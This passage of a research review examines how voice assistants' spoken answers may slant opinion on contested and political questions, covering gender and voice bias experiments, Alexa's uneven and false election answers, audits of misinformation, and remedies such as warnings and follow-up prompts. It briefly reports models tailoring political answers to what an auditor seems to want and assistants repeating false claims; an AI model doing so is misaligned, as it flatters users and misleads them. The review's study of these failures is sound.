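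The male-heavy pictures did not significantly change people's answers (p = 0.32). Vlasceanu and Amodio describe this as reinforcing the existing belief, but it could equally mean that the pictures had no effect. A second experiment, with 137 people, supports their view better. Sets of pictures with 90% men made answers more male (p = 0.005), and sets with 70% women moved them about three times as far in the other direction. People who already expect a man have more room to move towards a woman.

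This is a share effect on beliefs about men and women, and some of it is reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about perukers and sees nine men and one woman has grounds to think most perukers are men, but that is a poor reason to hire a man.

### Whether words do the same

A smart speaker without a screen answers only in words, which may have less influence than pictures. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 423 Americans used Google to find either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

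People who searched for pictures gave ratings that were 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. For people who searched for text, the difference was 0.001 (p = 0.56). The descriptions people found were much less gendered than the pictures, which probably explains why the two results differ. For example, a photograph of a doctor shows a man or a woman, but a written description often doesn't include the doctor's gender.

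This result is less precise than it seems, which weakens the case that the words of a spoken answer are fairly harmless. The researchers could rule out only text effects of 0.11 or larger, nearly twice the effect of the pictures. They also took no ratings before the search. And the experiment was in English, which lets a speaker leave gender out. Vlasceanu and Amodio point out that Spanish has separate words for a male and a female doctor, so a speaker often has to pick one.

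Strongly stereotyped written advice can make people's judgements more stereotyped. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Alone, people tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. Recommendations that always fitted the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, while those that always contradicted them reversed it.

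The stereotyped advice had more influence. In a replication with 191 people, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations but only 29% of the bias in the opposite ones. The difference arose because people resisted recommendations of "female" traits for men. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a before-and-after test of stereotypes in an AI's words. But the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so the results show that they followed it but not whether it changed their views of men and women.

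### A woman's voice by default

Even a spoken answer with no gendered words is heard in a voice, usually a female one. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) cite a 2019 estimate that about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. The worry is that people who regularly give orders to a female voice may come to associate women with serving others. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* recounts that in 2017 journalists found that Alexa, Siri and other assistants gave coy, submissive replies to insults and sexual requests. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, titled a 2019 report "I'd blush if I could" after one of Siri's replies.

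Most experiments have instead tested whether listeners trust male and female voices differently, and the results conflict. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Goodman and Mayhorn in which people trusted female voices more, but relied less on an assistant's information the higher the assistant's pitch. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes earlier work in which people trusted a feminine voice more to control a home and a masculine one more to control an office. It also reviews work in which people tended to trust voices of their own gender, and women were more sceptical than men of both kinds of voice.

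The topic may matter too. In an online shopping experiment, *The Effect of Gender Stereotypes in Voice Commerce* (2023), a female voice that recommended a product associated with women led people to reconsider their choice. Accent can matter more than gender. National Geographic reports a 2020 survey in which most men and women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, but a local accent affected how credible a voice seemed, whatever its gender.

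These findings show how existing stereotypes affect trust in a voice, but they don't show whether hearing the voice changes those stereotypes. They matter for balance because, if an assistant read the PRO answers about zoos in a woman's voice and the CON answers in a man's, an even split could still favour the side read in the voice the listener trusted more.

A gender-neutral voice may not solve the problem. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) cites one study which found that people perceived ambiguous voices much like male and female ones, with no effect on trust. But listeners often assign a male or female gender to voices designed to be genderless, such as Q. Conversely, Mooshammer and Etzrodt note that some people regard assistants with female voices as neutral. The review also mentions a simpler proposal, that assistants choose a voice at random or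 switch between several.

No experiment appears to have measured people's views of women before and after they used an assistant with a female voice. It is also unclear how those views would change. Hearing a female voice set timers and apologise might strengthen the association between women and service, while hearing one explain the arguments about nuclear energy might strengthen an association between women and expertise. Researchers could test this by giving some households an assistant with a male voice and others one with a female voice for several months, and asking everyone for their views of men and women before and after.

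### The voice of the person asking

A spoken question carries clues to the speaker's sex, age and accent that the same question in text lacks. Systems that turn speech into text before they answer discard most of these clues. Newer speech models process the audio directly, so they could answer an old man and a young woman differently even if both used the same words.

The main test of whether models stereotype speakers by voice is Spoken StereoSet, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Speak Your Mind* (2025), a synthetic voice reads a short passage, such as one about crying like a child, and the model chooses among three continuations. One fits a stereotype of the speaker's group, one goes against it, and one is irrelevant. The words reveal nothing about the speaker, so the model can infer the group only from the voice.

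In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaned-up version of this test on eight speech models, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. Each model got the passages as text and as speech, with and without a written label giving the speaker's age group or gender. The table shows the average change in stereotyped choices, in percentage points.

| Speaker | Speech instead of text, no label | Adding a label to the speech |
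|---|---|---|
| Elderly | +4.0 | +20.1 |
| Young adult | −3.2 | +9.2 |
| Female | +2.1 | +4.7 |
| Male | −1.4 | +3.4 |

The voice probably has a smaller effect than the first column suggests. A continuation that fits the stereotype of the elderly generally seems to contradict the stereotype of the young. If so, +4.0 for elderly speakers and −3.2 for young ones both mean that the models chose more "elderly" continuations. Speech would then have shifted the models in that direction whatever the speaker's age, and age would account for a difference of only 0.8 points. For gender, the same calculation gives 0.7 points.

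Labels had a much larger effect because they moved choices for each group towards that group's stereotype. On the same reading, the gap between elderly and young speakers grew to about 30 points, and the gap between women and men to about 9. An assistant that has a customer's age from an account may therefore be more concerning than one that has only the customer's voice. Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that most of the stereotyping comes from the underlying language model, since the models behaved similarly with text.

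Small differences between voices don't prove that a model is fair, because it may fail to recognise who is speaking. These are the results of four models for elderly speakers. In the last two columns, 50% would be balanced.

| Model | Recognised elderly voices | Stereotyped choices from voice alone | Stereotyped choices with age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 53% | 85% |
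| Voxtral | 13% | 49% | 76% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44% | 54% |

Voxtral looked balanced until the researchers gave it the speaker's age, so a version that was better at recognising age from a voice might stereotype more. But Qwen3-Omni recognised most elderly voices and still made little use of that information. Better recognition may be necessary for this kind of stereotyping but not sufficient.

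The researchers also gave the models descriptions of a child's style and an adult's, and asked them to answer in the style that matched the speaker's age. The models were much more likely to use the child's style when the same request was spoken rather than written, even when the speaker was an adult. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training for conversation favours simple, friendly answers. If this carries over to ordinary use, adults who ask aloud might get simpler answers than adults who type, and those simpler answers could leave out the other side of an argument.

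The test used only synthetic voices, and it had models choose from a list, which is different from composing an answer. Newer tests address some of these limits. *Speak Your Mind* uses 149 of the Spoken StereoSet recordings but lets models continue the speech freely, and *VIBE* (2026) combines open-ended answers with recordings of real people. Another newer test, *VoiceBBQ* (2025), is an existing written test read aloud, and Ambilduke and colleagues object that its stereotypes lie mainly in the words.

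Accent is the largest gap in the research. Most of the eight models understood speakers with different accents about equally well, but Ambilduke and colleagues did not test whether accent triggered stereotypes. They also did not ask the models contested questions, so their results don't show whether the share of PRO and CON arguments varies with the speaker. Researchers could easily test this without recruiting listeners. They could record people of different ages and accents asking whether zoos should exist, play each recording to an assistant many times, and count the arguments on each side.

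## What commercial voice assistants have said on political questions

Researchers wrote or arranged most of the slanted answers described so far, but commercial assistants have also given slanted answers to political questions. Two of the best-documented cases involve Amazon's Alexa. Both had ordinary technical causes and they favoured opposite sides. Systematic audits are a better guide than individual cases to how often assistants make mistakes, but audits of spoken answers have checked for false or irrelevant statements, not missing arguments.

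### Reasons to vote for Harris but not for Trump

On 3 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, a video spread on X in which a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not provide content promoting a specific party or candidate. She then asked the same question about Kamala Harris, and Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". According to The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), other people appeared to get the same uneven answers on their own devices.

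Amazon called the answers errors, and its employees manually blocked Alexa from giving reasons to support one candidate over another. According to internal documents obtained by the Post, the problem came from Info LLM, a component that Amazon had added late in 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. With Info LLM, Alexa had at first made fewer errors on political questions.

Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* explains why Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for Trump when it gave them for Harris, although the article relies on one unnamed person familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. Amazon employees had written fixed refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden. They had not written one for Harris, who entered the race only on 21 July, because very few people were asking about her. Without a fixed refusal, the software could compose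 reasons to vote for her.

The rule also depended on the question's wording. When someone asked why they should *not* vote for Trump, Alexa gave several reasons, including concerns about his position on immigration. Amazon has since added refusals for all candidates and for some other election questions.

Millions of people saw the video, but few can have heard the pro-Harris answer from their own speaker before the video appeared. In the 43 days before it spread, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. In the simulated Alexa experiment, a single answer gained the favoured candidate 23 supporters per 100 listeners. At that rate, Harris would have gained about 50 supporters if all 225 requests came from different people and each person heard praise for her. The real number was probably lower, since many people who ask for reasons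 to vote for a candidate already lean that way.

Applying the rule evenly would not have produced a balanced answer either. If Alexa had answered both questions, each person would have heard only the case for the candidate they asked about, and if it had refused both, nobody would have heard anything about either candidate.

### A stolen election, according to Rumble

A year earlier, Alexa's errors had favoured Trump. Reporters found that it answered some questions about the 2020 election falsely and others correctly. The table gives examples from The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023).

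| Alexa's answer | Source that Alexa named |
|---|---|
| Massive fraud stole the election | Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives |
| Irregularities pointed to fraud in major cities | Substack, a newsletter service |
| Trump won Pennsylvania | A contributor to Alexa Answers, where customers write replies |
| There is no evidence of widespread fraud | CNN |
| Joe Biden won | Reuters |

Alexa at that time converted a spoken question to text and retrieved what seemed most relevant from a variety of sources. A small change in wording could therefore change the source of the answer from Reuters to Rumble, and the user heard only that one source.

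Google Home also relied on a single source, a local television station, but it answered correctly that even Trump's attorney general had said the election was not stolen. Alexa's answers differed because it could draw on sources nobody had vetted. Amazon declined to explain why Alexa could use them, and said it had given the wrong answers only a small number of times. Alexa began refusing to answer the questions the Post had reported, but other questions still produced claims of fraud.

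These answers were false as well as one-sided, and giving both sides equal time would also have misled listeners. Meredith Broussard, who studies bias in technology, suggested to the Post that the inconsistency might have come from an attempt at balance. She said developers sometimes alternate between sources popular on the left and on the right, although their quality varies dramatically. Amazon has not confirmed that it did this.

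A voice assistant can give a false answer even when it draws on a reliable source. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports tests in which Alexa read out false claims and credited them to organisations that had debunked them. For example, Alexa said that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists, and attributed this to the Australian Associated Press, which had reported the opposite. Amazon said its systems had taken the claims out of context. The same fault could make an answer to a contested question one-sided if the software repeated an argument from an article but left out the article's rebuttal.

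### What an early audit of Alexa measured

Incidents like these come to light because someone notices a bad answer, so they don't show how many good answers the assistant gave. To find that out, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and count all the results.

In *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) audited Alexa's answers to questions about the news over two weeks in the autumn of 2019. Each day they asked about 20 topics trending on Google, wording the question for each topic in four ways, such as "What happened to" and "What is new with". A synthetic voice asked the questions to a smart speaker in a quiet room, and software transcribed the replies.

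| Stage | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Asked | 1,112 |
| Alexa responded | 1,024 |
| Alexa appeared to understand the topic | 777 |
| The answer was relevant | 556 |
| The answer was relevant and accurate | 553 |

Only half of the questions got an answer that was both relevant and accurate, though just three relevant answers contained an error. Alexa's typical failure in 2019 was to give an irrelevant answer. When asked about a killing at a Popeyes restaurant, it talked about Popeye the cartoon character. During the congressional inquiry into impeaching Trump, it answered "What is going on with the impeachment?" with a Wikipedia passage that went back to George Washington.

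Alexa handled political questions less well than lighter ones. It gave relevant answers to 41% of the hard news questions it responded to, compared with 57% for sport, celebrities and similar topics. It named no source in 60% of its responses to questions it understood, which made those answers harder to check. Another 19% of the responses came from Wikipedia and 1.4% came from a news organisation.

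The audit measured relevance, accuracy and timeliness, but not stance. An accurate answer could have mentioned only the case for the impeachment and still received full marks.

Other researchers did little to follow this up at the time. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* found only three papers on misinformation. In tests on vaccine questions, Google Assistant and Siri did reasonably well, while Alexa understood fewer questions and was less likely to use authoritative sources.

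### Twenty false claims and three voice assistants

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, ran a newer audit of assistants that compose their answers with language models (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *Risky AI*). It put 20 false claims to ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+, the AI version of Alexa. There were five claims each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation.

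The testers used three prompts for each claim. A neutral question asked whether it was true, a leading question assumed that it was, and a third prompt asked for a radio-style script presenting it as fact. The table shows how often each assistant repeated the false claims. The figures for neutral questions to ChatGPT and Gemini come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, and the figures for leading questions are calculated from the totals.

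| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10–15% | 15–20% | 0% |
| Request for a script | About half | About half | 0% |
| All 60 prompts | 22% | 23% | 0% |

The overall figures of 22% and 23% are a poor guide to ordinary use, because most of the failures came from requests for propaganda. The first row covers good-faith questions about whether a claim is true, and there each of the two assistants got one claim out of 20 wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The higher rates for leading questions fit the evidence that one-sided wording affects answers, though the difference is only a few claims.

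Alexa+ did much better than its predecessor did in 2023. Amazon credits safeguards, testing and partnerships with news organisations, including Reuters, the Associated Press and more than 200 local newspapers. NewsGuard concludes that access to accurate news can prevent false answers, but its audit can't show that this was the reason for the improvement. The companies don't disclose enough about their data and safeguards to explain the differences between the assistants. NewsGuard also counted refusals as successes, so an assistant that refused every question would also have scored 0%.

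The audit also does not show that voice assistants make more errors than written ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that a similar NewsGuard test of written chatbots found false information in 35% of responses on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. But the two tests used different claims and products and were run on different dates.

### Counting imbalance instead of errors

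An assistant could get a perfect score on NewsGuard's test and still give only one side of every contested question. Measuring imbalance requires a standard for what an answer should contain, and so far researchers have mostly tried to measure it in text.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, collected answers to about 4,360 queries from four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European and US elections. In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past elections or media coverage would predict. In the US, Google favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters, while the other search engines favoured topics that mattered more to Democrats. However, these findings concern attention, and a critical article about a far-right party counts as a mention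 just as a favourable one does.

In the most realistic recent audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states used their own accounts to ask about the US midterm elections in the days before the vote. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told the memory setting.

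With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). This small average slant came from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial differences in tone or sources. Individual answers sometimes varied much more. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on.

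Such recommendations were rare, appearing in two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In the same week, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Both reports can be true because even a rare fault will produce many examples when millions of people ask.

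These results are preliminary and concern written answers. But if a voice assistant used its memory in the same way, Democrats and Republicans in one household could hear slightly different accounts of the same election from the same smart speaker. That would affect polarisation more than average opinion.

### How many people ask

No current survey gives a good figure for how many people put political questions to a voice assistant. The available figures measure related habits.

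| Habit | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have a smart speaker | US adults, 2026 | 35% |
| Use AI chatbots to search for information | US adults, 2026 | 42% |
| Use AI chatbots to get news | US adults, 2026 | 13% |
| Use AI chatbots for news every week | 48 countries and territories, 2026 | 10% |
| Use a smart speaker for news | 18 countries, older data | 2.2% |

The first three figures come from a survey of 5,119 people in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The fourth is from Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which puts the 2025 figure at 7%. None of these four figures separates chatbot users who speak from those who type. The last figure is specific to voice. WARC took it from YouGov and Reuters Institute data published no later than 2024, and the UK figure was higher, at 5.4%.

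Chatbots are a minor source of news. Only 1% of people call them their main source, and Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) shows no growth over the past year in the US, the UK, France or Germany. 52% of people get news from television and 54% from social media and video networks. More people may use chatbots during elections. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. *Polistemics* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 13% of eligible voters for the 2024 UK election.

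Amazon's own count from the Harris incident is more direct, and it is low. A market research company forecast that more than 75 million Americans would use Alexa at least once a month in 2024. If that was right, Alexa received about one request for reasons to vote for Trump per 5,000 users in six weeks of a presidential campaign. People surely phrased political questions in other ways too, and habits may have changed since assistants became better at conversation.

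Frequency is necessary but not sufficient for an effect on public opinion. If 10% of adults heard the same slanted answer, it moved them by half a point on a 7-point scale, and 40% of that change lasted, as in the chatbot research described earlier, the national average would move by 0.02 points. A larger effect would require more people to ask, or the same people to ask again and keep hearing the same side.

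Alexa's record does not show a slant of that kind. One incident favoured the Democratic candidate and the other supported a false Republican claim. The gap in the refusal rule lasted at most six weeks, and Amazon closed it within two hours of the video's appearance. Alexa may have made the claims about 2020 for longer, since it is unclear when they started, but it answered a slightly different question correctly. Neither the reporters nor the auditors measured what listeners believed afterwards, so any lasting effect on their opinions is unknown.

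### Rules about parties, but not about issues

Amazon has stated a rule on political balance that applies to spoken answers. It told the Post in 2024 that it designed Alexa to inform customers "without showing preference for any particular political party or politician". Amazon has enforced this rule mainly by having Alexa refuse to answer. When the Post's reporters asked which presidential candidate was better, one of Alexa's replies was "I don't think bots should influence elections".

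This rule covers parties and candidates, but not how Alexa should answer a question about nuclear energy, abortion or zoos. Refusing to answer such questions would make the assistant much less useful, and most of the experiments on slanted answers have found their effects with questions of this kind. No published rule from OpenAI, Google or Apple appears to deal specifically with political balance in spoken answers. Google and Microsoft had their chatbots refuse election questions in 2024, but the reason they gave was concern about errors.

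The companies have been more willing to name their sources. Before the 2020 election, Amazon listed the Associated Press, Ballotpedia and RealClearPolitics among the sources of Alexa's voting data, and Siri drew on the Associated Press and Apple News, according to VentureBeat's *Voice assistants are doing a poor job of conveying information about voting*. Outsiders can use such a list to see where an answer might come from, but not to predict which argument the assistant will give when there is time for only one.

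### Answers that leave no public record

Outsiders can check a company's promise of balance only by collecting its assistant's answers, and spoken answers are hard to collect. The evidence against Alexa in 2024 began with one person filming her speaker. Reporters and other users had to repeat the question on their own devices before Amazon changed the answer, and some devices responded differently. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* describes an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, that answered the question about Trump with the date of the 2020 election.

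Researchers who audit written chatbots often send questions automatically through a programming interface. Alexa had no such interface in 2019, so Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos had to play each question aloud and wait a minute before the next. They asked about 80 questions in an evening. At that rate, a researcher would need two and a half evenings to collect the roughly 200 answers to one question needed to tell a 60% share of PRO answers from an even split. Testing five topics with four wordings each would take 50 evenings for one device and one account.

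Transcription also adds errors. When the synthetic voice spoke 144 topic names as a check, Amazon's software transcribed only 77% of them correctly. Some of Alexa's apparent failures to understand questions may therefore have come from the researchers' own equipment.

Testing through a programming interface would be faster but less realistic. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that chatbots behave differently in the products people use, which add their own instructions, search tools and memory. The form of the test can also affect the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt their political answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking, so answers to a series of survey questions may partly reflect what an auditor seems to want.

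The companies could answer many of these questions from their own records, as Amazon's count of requests shows, but they rarely publish those records. Users could also provide data, as they did for some earlier research on smart speakers, which used the history logs of households that agreed to take part. Researchers could ask volunteers to put the same contested questions to their own speakers and then donate those log entries, after removing anything private. The ChatGPT audit used a similar procedure with a browser extension and took four days.

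## Experiments that try to make listeners hear both sides

If changing how a system presents its answers removes a shift in opinion, the change is also a clue to what caused the shift. The clearest tests used results shown on screens, where researchers added warnings and labels to slanted results. Remedies for spoken answers are newer, and researchers have mostly tested whether they affect what people ask or hear, not what people believe afterward.

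### Warnings and alternating results

Shortly before the 2015 British general election, Epstein and colleagues asked 3,600 people, most of them American, to search for information about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Two-thirds got a slanted ranking, with all 15 results for one candidate above all 15 for the other. The rest got results that alternated between the candidates.

The researchers also varied the warnings. A third of the participants got none, a third saw a banner naming the favoured candidate, and a third saw the banner and a mark beside every result showing which candidate it favoured. The table covers the 800 people in each group who saw a slanted ranking.

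| Warning | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away from him | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 29 | 39.0% |
| Banner | 120 | 32 | 22.1% |
| Banner and marks | 102 | 50 | 13.8% |

The fuller warning removed about two-thirds of the effect without reordering the results, so the ranking can't have worked simply by putting one candidate first. The marks led people to click more and read longer around the 16th result, where the page switched to the other candidate. This fits the evidence that the share of each side matters.

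But some people may have turned against the candidate because the search page favoured him, which isn't obviously wiser than supporting him for that reason. The number who switched away from him rose from 29 to 50, which accounts for about a fifth of the fall in his net gain.

With alternating results and no warning, 91 of 400 people (23%) still changed their vote, 52 to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. Among those who saw a slanted ranking without a warning, 26% changed their vote. The slant seems to have affected the direction of the changes more than their number.

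Alternating the results changes both their order and what people read near the top, so it doesn't show which matters. By the researchers' measure, though, the alternating list slightly favoured Cameron, and he gained nothing from it. A small advantage in position may have little effect when both sides are near the top.

Noticing a slant did not reliably protect people from it. Among people who saw no warning, VMP was 67.9% for the few who mentioned bias and 36.8% for the rest. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may take an unexplained slant as a sign that the favoured candidate deserves it. In one of the simulated Alexa groups, however, people who reported bias moved less than the others.

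A listener who hears a warning can only distrust the answer or ask for another, whereas a reader can scroll down to the other candidate's results. Alternating the sides should carry over to speech more easily than warnings, because listeners only have to keep listening.

### Labels that changed clicks but not opinions

*Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* tested similar marks on 203 people with views at the ends of the scale. The top four results either opposed the person's view or were neutral, and the other six were evenly mixed. One group saw plain results, and a second saw a coloured label (against, neutral or in favour) on each result. A third group saw the labels and also highlights on the words that had led the software to choose them.

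The researchers scored how evenly each person's clicks were spread across the three stances, from 0 if all went to one stance to about 1.1 if they were evenly divided. On pages with neutral results at the top, the average score was 0.24 without labels, 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and highlights. On slanted pages, the average rose less, from about 0.52 to 0.64. Labels made a significant difference overall, but adding highlights had no further detectable effect.

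A higher score isn't always an improvement, because someone who reads three neutral articles scores 0 even if each article gives both sides. People who saw no labels clicked on more neutral results, so the labels partly shifted people from neutral articles to partisan ones from both sides.

Opinions moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points in all six conditions. Everyone started at one end of the scale, so any change meant their view had softened. The researchers found no convincing evidence that labels or slant affected how much it softened, although a study with groups of about 34 people could easily miss a small effect. Reading a wider range of results may not be enough to change how far people with strong views move. Labels would be less reliable in ordinary use than in the study, which showed only results that the software had classified correctly.

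### Prompting listeners to ask

Instead of labelling an answer, an assistant could encourage the listener to ask for what is missing. Gohsen, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of doing this in *Guiding Oral Conversations*. They had 965 people listen to ten short recordings each and type the first question that came to mind. Each recording contained three topics to ask about, and the researchers drew attention to one of them.

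In one scenario, people listened to arguments for and against universal basic income. The others involved a museum exhibition and a choice between products. The table shows how often people asked about the highlighted topic.

| Technique | Basic income arguments | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what else the listener wants to know about the topic | 50% | 50% |
| Repeating the topic | 33% | 23% |
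| Moving the topic to the end | 28% | 21% |
| Stressing it in the voice | 25% | 18% |
| Pausing before and after it | 22% | 18% |
| Adding an echo | 22% | 15% |

The direct question worked best by a wide margin. Gohsen and colleagues conclude that every technique had some effect, but the echo may have had none. Their totals imply that people asked about echoed topics and unhighlighted topics at the same rate, roughly 15% of the time. Repeating a topic also made people more frustrated.

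Even the direct question failed half the time, though the study required everyone to ask something. Outside a study, a person cooking dinner may ask nothing. The researchers recorded people's questions and what they thought of the task and the recordings, but not their opinions on basic income, so the experiment doesn't show whether hearing the answers would have changed anyone's view.

The wording of a spoken suggestion also matters. *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants* (2023) used 6,681 questions and hints written by people to train software that suggests follow-up questions. Stringing several questions together made poor hints, and people strongly preferred ones that sounded like natural sentences. A hint might say, "You could also ask what critics say about zoo enclosures." But an assistant could use the same technique to steer people towards one side by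 always suggesting another argument for zoos.

### Tracking the arguments a person avoids

A more ambitious approach is to work out which arguments a person has missed and offer those. Annalena Aicher, Wolfgang Minker and Stefan Ultes, who study systems that discuss arguments with their users, call the problem a "self-imposed filter bubble". People create this kind of bubble themselves by pursuing arguments that fit their beliefs and ignoring the rest, whereas an ordinary filter bubble forms when software selects what they see.

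Aicher, Minker and Ultes (2022), in *Towards Modelling Self-imposed Filter Bubbles in Argumentative Dialogue Systems*, look for the bubble with four indicators:

- how far the person engages with the arguments in a reflective way
- how important they consider each subtopic
- how much they know about the topic that is true
- how much they believe about it that is false

For example, someone who opposes zoos might ask three times about cruelty and rank conservation as unimportant. A system that tracked these indicators could detect that the person had heard almost nothing about breeding programmes. A count of PRO and CON answers would show that the person had heard mostly one side, but not which subject was missing.

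Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model*, built such a model into a working system and tested it online with 102 people. They report that the model was valid and usable. The study was groundwork for a remedy and did not test one. In *Towards Breaking the Self-Imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), they added a strategy for getting users out of the bubble during the conversation.

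Speech suits this approach in one respect, because a conversation leaves a complete record of which arguments the system has read out. *Natural Language Understanding for Argumentative Dialogue Systems in the Opinion Building Domain* (2021) describes BEA, a related system that presents arguments in a spoken dialogue to help people form an opinion rather than to win a debate. For *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, researchers collected 183 conversations in which students played the part of the machine and tried to help people understand the other side without trying to change their minds.

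Understanding the other side is difficult even when a system chooses the arguments carefully. Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, tested this with a written dialogue about hunting. Of the 79 participants, 63 finished. Each read five viewpoints and answered five questions about each one, such as what reasons and assumptions lay behind it.

For 31 participants, the system compared viewpoints on a single scale from strongly against hunting to strongly for it. For the other 32, it recorded a position on each of five aspects, including hunters themselves and hunting as an outdoor activity. Both versions excluded viewpoints too far from the person's own, then chose the remaining viewpoint that added most to what the person had already seen.

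There were 15 positions to cover, three on each of five aspects. The detailed version covered an average of 13.7, and the simple version 11.0. All 15 came up in 22 of the 32 detailed sessions but in only one of the 31 simple ones.

The detailed version's wider coverage didn't detectably improve people's understanding. When they tried to reconstruct one of the viewpoints afterwards, they got 48.7% of its positions right with the detailed version and 43.9% with the simple one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have given 33.3%. People's reasons were no more developed with the detailed version. These people had read the viewpoint and written five answers about it, yet they remembered fewer than half of its positions, so someone who hears it once will probably remember less.

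### Warning sounds

Platforms can attach warning labels to dubious posts on a screen. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that these labels don't reach people while they listen to a podcast, which is when the persuasion happens.

Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina (2024), in *Everything We Hear*, propose using a sound to mark a doubtful passage without interrupting the speaker. They designed an experiment in which they would insert false statements into two synthetic podcasts of about 155 words each, one on altitude sickness and one on carpenter bees. Some listeners would hear alarm bells, and others would hear a sound related to the subject, such as a distorted swarm of bees. The sound would play before the false passage, after it, both before and after it, or during it. A control group would hear no warning.

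Afterwards, listeners would answer questions about the content and try to identify the false part. They might not understand the warning, because a buzzing noise in a podcast about bees could be mistaken for decoration. No trial with listeners appears to have followed.

The software would also have to recognise false claims as people made them. Chun and colleagues tested a program on recorded conversations using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The program scored 0.71 with the whole conversation and 0.68 with only the 15 seconds before a claim. A live warning would be closer to the second case and would often be wrong.

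Warning sounds suit false statements better than one-sided answers. An answer that says only that zoos breed endangered animals is one-sided but true, so an alarm would be misleading. The listener needs to hear the other argument, which a sound can't provide.

### Naming sources and admitting limits

An assistant could also tell people where its answer comes from and what might be wrong with it. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people, using text rather than speech. Each person rated ten answers of up to three sentences. Some were good, while others contained errors, favoured one view or covered only part of the subject.

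Most people also saw a source, the system's confidence in its answer and, for flawed answers, a note about possible limitations. In half of these groups, the explanations were deliberately poor. For example, the source might not support the answer, or the only limitation noted for a controversial topic might be that the information could be out of date.

Poor explanations made the answers seem less useful, but participants did not rate flawed answers as less fair than good ones. Nor did they rate answers as less well supported when the source failed to support them. Whether confidence and limitations were presented in words or graphics made no clear difference to how useful participants found the answers. This is mildly encouraging for speech, which has only words, but these participants could reread the words and open the sources.

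A second experiment had more encouraging results. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues had 27 people judge written answers to ten questions, including one on how Watergate affected Richard Nixon's legacy. Each answer covered several views equally, mentioned several but developed only one, or gave only one view. People rated the single-view answers as less diverse and less balanced, and were less satisfied with them.

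The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the first experiment, only some of the flawed answers favoured one view, so averaging across all of them may have hidden how people reacted to the one-sided ones. In the second, the researchers made the imbalance easy to see and asked participants about it directly. Neither experiment shows that a listener would notice a missing argument unprompted.

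### Sixty words on zoos

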